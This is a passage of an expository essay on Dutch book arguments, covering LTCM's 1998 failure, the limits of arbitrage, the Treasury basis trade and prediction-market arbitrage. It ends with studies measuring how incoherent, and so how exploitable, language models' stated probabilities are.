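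The losses continued in September. The President's Working Group found that by the 21st, LTCM could have defaulted within two days. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought LTCM's main trading partners together, because a sudden sale of the fund's positions might have disrupted markets that were already fragile. Another group of investors offered to buy the portfolio on the morning of the 23rd, but the deal fell through. Fourteen firms then put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund, and the original owners kept a stake worth $400 million.

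The new owners had sold off the positions by the end of 1999. MacKenzie's earlier essay in the London Review of Books, *Fear in the Markets*, reports that they made a profit. Their profit doesn't prove that LTCM's trades were sound when it made them, because the new owners bought in at the prices of September 1998.

### Wrong probabilities

LTCM's risk model implied that the fund's value would have a standard deviation of 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month if months are independent. The August loss was more than ten times the monthly figure. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe.

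LTCM assumed more risk than its historical data showed. The dollar swap spread had varied with a standard deviation of 0.12 points a year, and the model used 0.15. The correlations between its trades had been 0.1 or less over five years, and LTCM assumed about 0.3 in its analyses. Until 1998 the fund's returns were steadier than the model predicted, but in the crisis the correlations rose to around 0.7.

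To see how much this matters, take *n* trades of equal size, each with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ).

Perold lists 13 major positions. If 13 equal trades each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the total has a standard deviation of 5.3σ when ρ is 0.1, 7.7σ when it is 0.3 and 11.1σ when it is 0.7. A jump in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore raises the standard deviation by a little over 40%. That would make the August loss a seven-standard-deviation event instead of a ten, which is still too improbable to be credible, so the individual trades must also have moved much further than LTCM had allowed for.

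Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, blames the fund's failure on its reliance on a short stretch of history and its concentration of risk. He also criticises the fund for using the same estimated volatilities and correlations to measure risk and to choose positions. Some trades will, by luck, look safer in a short sample than they are, and a method that searches for the safest-looking combination will tend to pick them. In the abstract of a 1999 version, Jorion writes that this approach favours trades that look like arbitrage on recent data but are bets against extreme events, much like selling options.

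On diversification, the President's Working Group also notes that LTCM traded in many countries, but nearly everywhere it was betting that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink.

Writers disagree about how blameworthy this was. Dionne (2019), in *Corporate Risk Management*, follows Jorion in saying that LTCM took highly risky positions and neglected risk management, and also blames its backers. MacKenzie rejects the charge of recklessness, partly because the fund's returns had been so steady and because it is hard to find anyone who called it reckless beforehand. But someone who sells insurance against rare disasters also earns steady returns until a disaster comes.

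On this explanation, LTCM, as the exploiter, erred more in its probabilities than in its list of possible outcomes. It knew that a rush to safe assets was possible and would lose it money. It had even bought what amounted to insurance against a default by the Italian government. Russia's default on its rouble debt was a surprise, because Russia could have printed the money, but LTCM's own losses there were small.

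### Too much borrowing

MacKenzie thinks blaming leverage is almost a tautology, since a fund that borrowed little would have survived. He compares it to explaining a plane crash by saying that the plane had left the ground. The trades also made little sense without borrowing. stories.finance's *How Much of a Good Trade Is Too Much?* gives an example with two imaginary kinds of dollar. Red dollars cost 90 cents and blue dollars cost 94.5, and people will be able to spend either kind in five years. Someone with 20 blue dollars can exchange them for 21 red ones and be sure of a 5% gain. A trading desk wants more than 5% over five years, so it borrows millions of blue dollars and exchanges them for red ones. It then has a problem if blue dollars become even more expensive.

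LTCM's leverage ratio in early 1998 was about 27 to 1, which matched the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of that year. The President's Working Group thought this comparison understated LTCM's risk. It judged that LTCM's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times that of a large dealer's trading portfolio, and noted that banks often have other income to offset trading losses.

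Returning capital made a large difference. The owners' stake in LTCM fell from $4.8 billion at the start of 1998 to $400 million, a loss of $4.4 billion. If the fund had kept the $2.7 billion it returned and lost the same amount, it would have had $3.1 billion left. It might also have lost less, because its trading partners would have had less reason to panic.

LTCM failed because it could not hold its positions until they paid off. Leverage explains why losses of this size were fatal, but not why so many prices moved against the fund at once.

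### A crowd in the same trades

MacKenzie attributes the failure to imitation. LTCM's profits were well known, and banks and other hedge funds copied its trades or found the same ones independently. Together they held what he calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. When some holders sold, prices moved against the rest, who then sold too.

The selling began before the Russian default. Salomon Brothers, by then part of a larger company, announced on 7 July that it was closing its US arbitrage desk. The department assigned to sell the desk's positions was not accountable for the resulting losses, so it sold them quickly. After the default, a large British bank with no tradition of such trading abandoned its bet on UK swap spreads. Other banks' risk limits required their traders to sell after losses, and many hedge funds feared that their investors would withdraw their money.

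To test this explanation, MacKenzie looked for cases in which arbitrageurs abandoning their positions would have had different effects from a general rush to safety. A rush to safety should have raised swap spreads everywhere, while an exit by arbitrageurs should have raised them most where LTCM and its imitators had bet that spreads would fall.

| Country | Average swap spread, June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Increase | Effect of a rise on LTCM |
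|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.52 points | 0.92 | 0.40 | Loss |
| United States | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.23 | Loss |
| Japan | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.07 | Neutral |
| France | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 | Gain |

The options market showed the same pattern. The implied volatility of five-year options rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points on the five American and European indices in which LTCM had sold options, but by only 4.7 points on Japan's Nikkei, in which it had not. MacKenzie had price data for nine of the 13 major positions, and all nine fit his explanation. Five of them conflict with the explanation that investors simply rushed to safety, and the other four may also conflict with it.

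He also points to September 2001, when the terrorist attacks set off another rush to safe assets. Far less money was in these trades then, perhaps a tenth as much, and Meriwether's new fund returned close to zero that month.

This is good evidence that the prices moved with arbitrageurs' positions, but the price data came from Meriwether's new firm, which had an interest in spreading responsibility for the fund's failure. As MacKenzie acknowledges, the same pattern would also appear if traders had been marking down whatever they thought LTCM owned, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of imitation from those of a run on the fund itself.

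If MacKenzie is right, LTCM's model of how other exploiters would behave failed. LTCM had assumed that wider spreads would attract bargain-hunting traders, who would narrow them again, but wider spreads drove traders out. Imitation by other traders also made LTCM's probability estimates less reliable, because five years of low correlations were a poor guide to markets in which the same people now held all the trades.

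### A run on the fund

At the end of August LTCM had about $4 billion of working capital, including a $900 million credit line, and was using only $2.1 billion to finance its positions, so it was not close to bankruptcy. On 2 September Meriwether sent investors a fax disclosing the August loss and inviting them to put in more money, since the price gaps were wider than ever. The fax was on the internet within minutes.

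Traders then avoided anything that LTCM might have to sell. The fund owned a small amount of "hurricane bonds", which insurers use to pass on the risk of storms. Their price fell by 20% that day, even though hurricanes had not become more likely.

The greater damage came through collateral. Under LTCM's contracts, whichever side was losing handed over government bonds to cover the loss at current market prices. This works well when everyone can see the prices, but in September some of these contracts hardly traded, so LTCM's trading partners could choose from a wide range of plausible prices. To protect themselves in case the fund failed, they chose prices that entitled them to more collateral. LTCM could dispute a price by asking three other dealers for quotes, but those dealers also expected the fund to fail. Unfavourable prices on index options cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half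 its losses that month.

LTCM had prepared for funding problems. Investors had to leave their money in for at least three years, and the fund kept cash in reserve in case haircuts rose. *LTCM*, a set of course questions on Perold's case, lists four funding risks that the fund managed: larger haircuts, repo loans running out, withdrawals by investors and loss of access to credit. The list does not include the risk that trading partners could choose the prices used to calculate what LTCM owed them.

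This explanation, like the one about leverage, attributes the failure to the exploiter's inability to hold its positions. It explains September better than August, when the fund lost $1.8 billion before the run began. Crowded trades and a risk model that didn't allow for them better explain the August losses, which the fund's leverage made large enough to start a run.

### A market is not one incoherent agent

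LTCM's failure is consistent with the Dutch book theorem. The theorem concerns the total result, after all bets have settled, of trading with a single agent that will take every bet at its stated prices. LTCM had no such agent to trade with, and it lost control of its positions before most of them could settle.

A market can also offer a sure profit when everyone in it is coherent. Suppose one person thinks rain is 60% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely. The first will pay 60 cents for a rain ticket, and the second will pay 60 cents for a dry one. An exploiter who sells to both makes the same 20 cents as it did from Agent A, though both buyers have coherent beliefs. Likewise, the Royal Dutch gap seems to have come from differences in how groups of shareholders were taxed, and the odd prices of some European bonds seem to have come from rules that made insurance companies hold them.

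Some of the price gaps reflected real differences between the assets rather than inconsistent pricing. Investors who pay extra for the newest government bond get one they can sell easily in a crisis. Part of LTCM's earnings in good years was compensation for holding bonds that were harder to sell, and in 1998 it needed to sell.

The case is better evidence on whether apparent inconsistencies lose investors money in practice. For four years they did, and LTCM profited from the price gaps. Eric Rosenfeld, one of its partners, told MacKenzie that opportunities became much scarcer as others joined in. After the crisis, most of the big American banks stopped this kind of trading, and spreads were still unusually wide more than a year later. Someone who bought overpriced Royal Dutch shares in 1997 and sold them at the height of the crisis did better than someone who had bought the cheaper Shell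 shares.

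## Can a trade with a certain payoff still ruin the trader?

A trade that must pay off can still ruin a trader who has to find more money before it does. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an example using futures contracts, which are agreements to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose identical contracts on German government bonds cost DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. On the delivery date, the trader can use the bonds received in London to fulfill the Frankfurt contract, so a profit of DM5,000 is certain.

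The trader doesn't get the DM5,000 at the start, though. The exchanges require deposits of DM3,000 and DM3,500, and they collect money from whoever is losing as prices move. Suppose the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 before the gap closes, and the exchanges require the full deposits throughout. One trader starts with DM10,000 and another with DM12,000.

| | Gap between the prices | First trader's money | Second trader's money |
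|---|---|---|---|
| Start | DM5,000 | DM10,000 | DM12,000 |
| The gap widens | DM10,000 | DM5,000, too little for the deposits | DM7,000 |
| The gap closes | 0 | DM5,000 | DM17,000 |

The first trader has to close the position at the worst moment and loses half their money, while the second makes the promised DM5,000, even though both were right about how the trade would end.

A trader with DM*K* who holds *n* pairs of contracts can survive if the gap widens by up to *K*/*n* − 6,500 marks. Smaller positions are safer, but if the gap can widen without limit, no position is completely safe. The trader in Davis and Hobson's weak arbitrage faced the same problem with a share price that had no upper limit.

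### Betting against people who are wrong

Price gaps can widen because the people who caused them become even more mistaken. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) model a market in which "noise traders" act on false beliefs that change unpredictably. Two assets pay the same fixed dividend, so the dividends carry no risk, but traders eventually have to sell to the next generation. An arbitrageur who buys the cheaper asset may have to sell it when noise traders like it even less. Arbitrageurs therefore take smaller positions, and the two prices can stay apart.

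The noise traders can even earn more on average than the arbitrageurs, because they hold more of the asset that their own changes of mind make risky. This doesn't make their beliefs correct, and they bear more risk for the extra return. But someone who judged the two groups by average profits would conclude that the arbitrageurs were mistaken.

### Investors who leave after a loss

Shleifer and Vishny add that arbitrageurs mostly manage other people's money. Their investors see the results but don't understand the trades. A loss may mean that the manager is incompetent, or that a price gap has widened and the trade has become more attractive. Investors who can't tell which is true may sensibly take their money out.

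In their model, an asset is certain to be worth 1 at the end, but noise traders undervalue it until then. Arbitrageurs start with 0.20 and invest all of it, which raises the price to 0.90. The noise traders then become more pessimistic, and the price would fall to 0.60 if no arbitrageurs were left to buy. How far it actually falls depends on what the investors do.

| Investors' response to losses | New price | Arbitrageurs' remaining funds | Amount of the asset they hold (0.222 at first) |
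|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the money lost | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.222 |
| Withdraw 20 cents for each dollar lost | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.214 |
| Withdraw $2 for each dollar lost | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The row with withdrawals of 20 cents per dollar lost is Shleifer and Vishny's own example, and the other rows follow from their formulas. Arbitrageurs buy more as the price falls only if someone replaces their losses. If investors withdraw $2 per dollar lost, arbitrageurs are out of the market when the asset offers a certain gain of two thirds.

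Fear of withdrawals affects prices before anyone loses money. If arbitrageurs in the 20-cent case think the pessimism has an even chance of deepening, they invest only 0.174 at first, and the price starts at 0.874.

Shleifer and Vishny consider the objections that withdrawals take time, that a fund's other trades may be doing well, and that contracts can stop investors from leaving. They reply that lenders can demand repayment sooner than investors can, that a manager's boss may close a losing trade, and that outsiders with fresh money rarely know enough about a specialised market to step in. LTCM had locked in its investors for years, but the run came from its trading partners.

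Even an arbitrageur with no outside investors may want to limit the trade. Liu and Longstaff (2004), in *Losing Money on Arbitrage*, show that a cautious investor who finds a textbook arbitrage but must put up collateral should often take a smaller position than the collateral rules allow. Even under the best policy, the trade typically shows losses before the prices converge, and its early results can look like those of an ordinary portfolio with a poor record. An earlier version, *Losing Money on Arbitrages* (2000), adds that it is sometimes best to ignore a pure arbitrage.

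The evidence for these theories is mixed. If risk keeps arbitrageurs away, pricing errors should be larger among shares whose prices swing a lot for company-specific reasons. In *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, Brav, Heaton and Li (2010) found strong support for this prediction among overvalued shares but none among undervalued ones. One possible reason is that anyone can buy an undervalued share, but a trader usually has to borrow an overvalued one to profit from it.

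### Royal Dutch, Shell and Palm

The price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell shares, which cost LTCM money in 1998, had existed for decades. Between 1980 and 1995, Royal Dutch ranged from about 35% too cheap relative to Shell to about 15% too expensive. A trader who bought the cheaper share and sold the other didn't need to forecast the price of oil, but couldn't predict how other people would price the two shares. The companies merged their shares in 2005.

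This would not have been a good trade even if LTCM had held it until the gap closed. The 8% gap took roughly four years to close, so the return would have been about 2% a year before financing costs.

The price gap was much larger for Palm, a maker of handheld computers, and it had an approximate closing date. In March 2000 Palm's owner, 3Com, sold about 5% of Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to 3Com's shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares per 3Com share. After the first day of trading, a Palm share cost about $95, so 1.5 Palm shares cost about $143, but a 3Com share cost only about $82.

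A trader could in principle buy one 3Com share, borrow and sell 1.5 Palm shares, and keep about $61. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the trader would return the borrowed ones and still own a share in the rest of 3Com. There was a small risk that 3Com would cancel the handout. The larger problem was that the public held so few Palm shares that traders struggled to borrow any, and lenders charged heavily for them. Most traders who wanted to exploit the prices had the right probabilities and a nearly complete list of outcomes, but lacked the means to make the trade.

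### August 2007

Statistical arbitrage doesn't have a certain payoff even at the end, so when a trade loses money, it is harder to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the trader couldn't hold the position long enough. In the week of 6 August 2007, many funds that used computer models to buy some shares and sell others short suffered record losses at the same time. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

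Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a strategy of this type and examined hedge-fund returns. They suggest that a large fund or trading desk had to sell its portfolio quickly, possibly to meet a demand for collateral. The sale moved prices against everyone with similar positions and put pressure on them to sell too.

In a 2011 version, they identify two waves of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and the other from the market's opening until 1 pm on 6 August. They also think that from 8 August, traders who normally buy from people in a hurry to sell withdrew their money.

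Khandani and Lo's simulated market-making strategy lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after it. If its forecasts had stopped working, it should have kept losing money. This suggests that the funds mainly misjudged other traders' behaviour, and that funding problems then forced some funds to sell at a loss. But the evidence is indirect, and not every strategy recovered as quickly. In portfolios of shares chosen by five measures, including price relative to book value and the trend in earnings, Khandani and Lo found signs of trouble from July until the end of the year.

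### The Treasury basis trade

In the Treasury basis trade, a hedge fund buys a US government bond with borrowed money and sells a futures contract that it can settle by delivering the bond, usually within three months. This contract forces the bond and futures prices together. Kashyap, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain that the trade makes money because asset managers like to hold government bonds through futures, which keep the bonds off their balance sheets, and hedge funds and dealers earn a small margin for holding the bonds instead. The trade can therefore be profitable even if everyone in the market has coherent beliefs.

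The margin is so small that funds borrow almost the whole price of the bonds. In *How sensitive is the Treasury cash-futures basis trade to funding condition shifts?*, Ramaswamy, De Vere and colleagues (2025) estimate that the trade's value typically moves by about 0.1% of the bonds' value in a month. A fund with $2 of its own money for every $100 of bonds would then gain or lose 5% of its capital. A funding shock would cause a similar loss if interest rates on the loans rose by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points with three months of the trade left. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it would be more dangerous if dealers became unable to lend or to buy bonds.

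The danger became real in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. For one five-year contract, the gap between the financing rate implied by futures prices and the actual rate widened by half a percentage point. This made the trade more attractive to anyone who could still borrow, but it caused losses for funds already in it. Their rapid selling made the turmoil worse. Some funds could not hold their positions until the delivery date, which was at most a few months away. The reporters Barbuscia and Chavez-Dreyfuss write that the Federal Reserve bought $1.6 trillion of government bonds during the episode.

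When new US tariffs shook markets in April 2025, many people expected the same thing to happen again. McKenna (2025) warned in Fortune that the Federal Reserve might have to step in if the trade, by then worth about $800 billion, unwound. Barbuscia and Chavez-Dreyfuss reported that funds were already cutting their positions. But Ramaswamy and colleagues later found that basis positions had been "notably stable".

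The swap-spread trade, which LTCM had also used, did unwind. In *Decomposing Hedge Funds' U.S. Treasury Exposures*, Monin (2026) estimates from regulatory filings that hedge funds held about $295 billion of these positions in March 2025. The funds cut their positions by $60 billion in April and $40 billion in May, then rebuilt them to about $305 billion by September. Part of the trade's appeal had been an expected loosening of bank rules, so its short-term success depended on that forecast being right.

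Both trades used borrowed money to buy government bonds, but only the basis trade had a delivery date that would soon force prices to converge. The delivery date may have helped, though it had not been enough in March 2020. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the calm mainly to dealers' continued ability to lend. The funds were also lucky, because volatile markets and rising long-term interest rates made their right to choose which bond to deliver more valuable.

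The basis trade had grown to about $830 billion by September 2025, roughly double its peak in early 2020. Fifty funds accounted for about 90% of hedge funds' total exposure to government bonds, so many of the positions could be sold at once.

### A fund that was simply betting

Amaranth, a hedge fund with about $9 billion, lost roughly $6 billion in September 2006, mainly on natural gas. It had bought gas for delivery in winter and sold gas for delivery in other months. This was not an arbitrage, though it resembled one, because gas delivered in March and gas delivered in April are different goods, and nothing fixes the gap between their prices. Amaranth would profit only if winter gas rose in price relative to gas for other months, and it fell instead.

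Amaranth's first mistake was to misjudge the probabilities. Demands for collateral then hastened its collapse, and its positions were so large that it couldn't sell them without moving the price. With more money it could have kept the bet open for longer, but it might still not have recovered its losses.

### Sure profits that traders did collect

Prediction-market tickets are similar to the rain tickets in the Dutch-book arguments. On Polymarket, people trade "yes" tickets, which pay $1 if something happens, and "no" tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. For each pair of tickets, the platform's software holds a full dollar until settlement. A trader who has bought both tickets for 95 cents can ignore any later change in their prices, because nobody can demand more money from the trader.

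*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025.

| Prices that were inconsistent | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on a single outcome | $10.6 million |
| Tickets on all the outcomes of one event | $29.0 million |
| Tickets in two logically linked election markets | $0.1 million |

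The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each.

Much of this money may have been made at some risk, because Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases made within about an hour of each other. Suppose someone buys "yes" for 40 cents and, after the price moves, buys "no" for 50. The second purchase locks in a profit of 10 cents, but until then the trader had an ordinary bet.

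Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used a stricter test, counting only complete sets of tickets bought within ten minutes and sets that traders bought and exchanged through the platform within about ten seconds. They left out the "yes" and "no" pairs on single outcomes because Polymarket runs each pair as one order book. For the same year they found $291,424, about a hundredth of the comparable $29 million.

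They estimated $1.12 million of profit across all their data, of which only $32,283 came from holding complete sets for settlement. The rest came through a converter that Polymarket provides. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. "No" tickets on A and B together pay $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise, which is the same as a dollar plus a "yes" ticket on C. The converter immediately exchanges the two "no" tickets for the dollar and the "yes" ticket. If the two "no" tickets cost $1.25 together and "yes" on C sells for 30 cents, the trader makes 5 cents at once and can use the money again.

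Polymarket has no converter for the opposite exchange. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 2,098 episodes of mispricing that traders would have needed the missing converter to exploit, but only 36 that they could exploit with the existing one. An older version of the platform had no converter, and the two kinds of mispricing were about equally common there. The two periods differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that traders correct prices much more reliably when they don't have to wait for their money. About a fifth of the converter profits came from sets that turned entirely into cash, but most of the rest were uncertain because they depended on what the returned tickets were worth.

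The remaining opportunities are often tiny. For *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) recorded order books for 173 basketball games every few seconds. They found only seven usable cases in which the "yes" and "no" prices in one market were inconsistent, and these lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. A trader who put up to $100 into each would have made $210 in total.

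Inconsistencies between linked markets were more common. For example, a ticket on the favourite winning and a ticket on the underdog either winning outright or losing by one point must together pay at least $1. Cheng and colleagues found 290 chances to buy such pairs for less, with a median return of about 1%. In three quarters of these cases, traders could buy only about 15 pairs on average, for a total profit of around 15 cents.

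Longer waits leave larger gaps between a ticket's price and its payoff. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, mention a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, in which "no" cost about 96 cents for months. A buyer could expect a 4.2% return, but had to lock up the money for most of the year. They estimate that traders in nearly certain tickets require an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. A set of tickets that costs 96 cents and pays a dollar in a year may therefore reflect the return traders require for waiting, rather than incoherent beliefs.

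Prices for the same event also persistently differ between platforms, typically by 2% to 4% even in heavily traded markets, as Gebele and Matthes (2026) found in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*. A trader can't cancel a "yes" on one platform against a "no" on another, and has to fund both positions until the event is settled.

The two tickets may not be bets on the same event. For New York's highest temperature, Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park while Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport, as in the rain gauge example. A human checker and the researchers' matching software both missed the difference. Someone who bought "yes" on one platform and "no" on the other could lose both bets, because their list of possible outcomes left out the case where the stations' readings differ.

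### Surviving until settlement

The terms of the trade matter just as much to someone who exploits a single incoherent agent. An exploiter who sells Agent A both weather tickets receives $1.20 and will owe $1 tomorrow. If the exploiter sets aside $1 and A can't ask for anything more before then, the $0.20 profit is safe.

But suppose the contract requires the exploiter to post collateral equal to the tickets' current price, and only A's prices are available. Overnight, A raises its price for each ticket to 90 cents. The exploiter now needs $1.80 but has only the $1.20 from the sale and 30 cents of its own. It defaults, and if A settles the contract at its own prices, A takes all $1.50. The exploiter loses everything because A's beliefs became less coherent, even though it could never have owed more than a dollar on the tickets.

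An exploiter that instead buys both tickets from A at 40 cents each has paid in full, so it faces no demands for collateral and makes a sure 25%. That is an excellent return if the tickets settle tomorrow, but if they settle in ten years it is only about 2.3% a year, and the exploiter might do better by lending the money to someone else.

An exploiter with a sure profit at settlement therefore threatens the agent only if the exploiter can avoid ruin until then and finds the wait worthwhile. The dean who collects $20 before offering any swaps has neither problem. An exploiter who must hold a position can reduce its risk by trading in small amounts, but then the agent also loses only small amounts.

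## How exploitable are current AI systems, and does it cost them anything?

Researchers can get a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to give a probability for almost any event. They can then treat those probabilities as ticket prices and calculate how much an exploiter could be sure of winning. Nobody can trade at these prices, so the profits below measure incoherence rather than actual losses.

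### Fourteen questions about one share

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked about each event in a separate conversation, and did this for 100 combinations of share and day. They then used linear programming, a standard method of optimizing under constraints, to find the stakes with the largest guaranteed profit, which equals the distance from the model's prices to the nearest coherent prices.

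The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download. An exploiter could guarantee an average profit of 0.21 cents per dollar staked against it, of which rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost 19.9 cents per dollar. The models in between included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

On an average day, GPT-OSS-120B would need a gap of about a fifth of a cent between its buying and selling prices for each $1 ticket to avoid exploitation, while Mistral Small 3.2 would need a gap of about 20 cents.

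The 15 models' guaranteed losses differed by a factor of nearly 100, but their accuracy differed much less. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. Ranking them by accuracy and by guaranteed loss still gave very similar orders, with a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

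### Linked questions and cups of coffee

Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two shares on the same day, then added questions about combinations, such as whether one share would fall sharply while the other rose slightly. The extra questions raised the guaranteed profit from betting against the model by 0.24 cents per dollar. Adding questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. The profit from the closely linked sets was about 0.1 cents per dollar higher for two shares, and 0.2 cents higher for two days.

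Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect and could increase incoherence tenfold. The largest increases came when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or said they felt optimistic. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning also made the answers less coherent. Some useful information, such as a news headline about the company, also increased incoherence, but a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced it. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

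An exploiter who can choose what else goes into a conversation may therefore be able to create opportunities for exploitation. But incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one message, and what remained was roughly the amount that rounding would produce.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference using questions about future political, economic and social events. They tested whether a model's probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to 1, whether it gave equivalent descriptions the same probability, and whether it rated an event at least as likely as anything that implied it. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, an exploiter could make a Dutch book in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, this fell to one in 10 cases for Google's Gemini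 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for its Gemma 4 31B.

A language model that can see the earlier questions seems to price the later ones differently, like the agent in Schick's objection, and it usually gets the prices right. This matters for the exploiter's behaviour model. To collect the profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated, an exploiter would have to trade with copies of the model that don't share a record of their trades. A company that runs thousands of separate conversations might offer that opportunity. Filbry and colleagues suggest giving AI scientists an explicit record of their beliefs to carry from one conversation to the next, which would also make this kind of exploitation harder.

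### Two prices for the same question

Rewording a question can change a model's price even if the meaning stays the same. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested this on four small models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The main comparison was between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Dragonevskiy took the model's price from the probability it gave to "yes" or "true" as the next word.

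Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if, in the first experiment, the typical guaranteed profit within a single format was below 5 cents per dollar for every model. The profit was below 2.5 cents for all four models and practically zero for two of them. Dragonevskiy continued the project but looked closely at trades between the two formats only after seeing this result, so the findings on those trades are more tentative.

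| Model | Typical profit within one format, per dollar staked | Average profit between formats, per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.4¢ | 15.1¢ |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.0¢ | 2.1¢ |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.01¢ | 6.4¢ |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 1.9¢ | 7.0¢ |

The exploiter has to buy one ticket and sell another, so a profit of 6.4 cents per dollar means that the two prices differed by about 13 cents on average. The largest Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. It was much less coherent about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer, where its typical loss on negations and paraphrases was 43 to 48 cents per dollar, close to the maximum of 50.

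Dragonevskiy also proves that training a model to predict text can produce such gaps. Suppose half the writers in the training data say that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and the other half say the opposite. Of those who favour the Amazon, 80% write formally and 20% casually, while the proportions are reversed among those who favour the Nile. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the Amazon an 80% chance after a formal question and a 20% chance after a casual one.

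An exploiter can therefore use formal language to sell the model an Amazon ticket for 80 cents, use casual language to buy one from it for 20 cents, and keep 60 cents whichever river is longer. In general, if the proportions are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the exploiter makes ρ dollars on the two trades. A larger model or more data wouldn't help, because this model already predicts the text as well as possible and its training never compares the answers to the two questions.

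One objection is that the model is right to use style as evidence, because style in the training data does indicate what the writer believes, and an agent should use its evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this for a model that is predicting text. But the model that answers users is wrong to keep treating style as evidence, because a user can ask the same question in either style, and that choice reveals nothing about rivers.

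This makes the model similar to the agent that misread the barometer, since both draw the wrong conclusion from what they observe. That agent's exploiter profited only on average, because the weather determined the reading, but the model's exploiter is certain to profit, because they choose both "readings" by choosing how to ask. The reply therefore shows that the model is exploitable, even if its prices were reasonable for the task it was trained on.

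The theorem doesn't determine how large the gaps will be in practice. It describes a perfect predictor of text, while the models in the experiment had received further training as assistants. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that finding gaps where the theorem predicts them is not a test of the theorem.

Reading the prices was also difficult. In one discarded run, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's apparent answers. An exploiter making this mistake would have bought the tickets it meant to sell.

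### Coherence through overconfidence

The largest Qwen model appeared coherent in another way, by being almost completely certain of most of its answers, including many about made-up people and places. Like the forecaster who was certain that every share price would rise by 150%, such a model can be coherent without being accurate. If it is certain that the Amazon is longer and that the Nile is shorter, nobody can make a Dutch book from those two answers, but if it is wrong, anyone who has looked up the rivers can win nearly a dollar on each ticket.

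Dragonevskiy concludes that larger models seem more coherent at least partly because they are more overconfident. Overconfidence makes a model harder to exploit for someone who knows only logic, but easier for someone who knows the facts. This pattern may be specific to how the developers trained these models, since SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than about invented ones.

Training against an exploiter can produce the same problem. Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen model to answer factual questions while penalising it for the profit an ideal trader could guarantee. In two of the four runs, the model became coherent by sacrificing accuracy. Some answers settled at 50% regardless of the question, and others became extreme and consistent but had little to do with the facts.

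Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for probabilities far from the known answers. Over ten runs, the typical guaranteed profit on a statement and its negation fell from 24 cents per dollar to 0.15 cents, and the average profit between formats fell from 9.7 cents to 4.1 cents. The model got 85% of new factual questions right, compared with 83% for models trained without either penalty. The added penalty alone did not reduce the profit between formats, so that improvement came from the trader.

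A small neural network could also learn to be the trader. Its inputs were the prices and simple features of the wording, with no indication of which combinations of tickets were genuine Dutch books and which were decoys. After training, it placed about 75% of its stakes on genuine ones, up from about half. So an exploiter can find Dutch books by trial and error, at least when mistakes only use up training time.

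### Does fixing incoherence improve forecasts?

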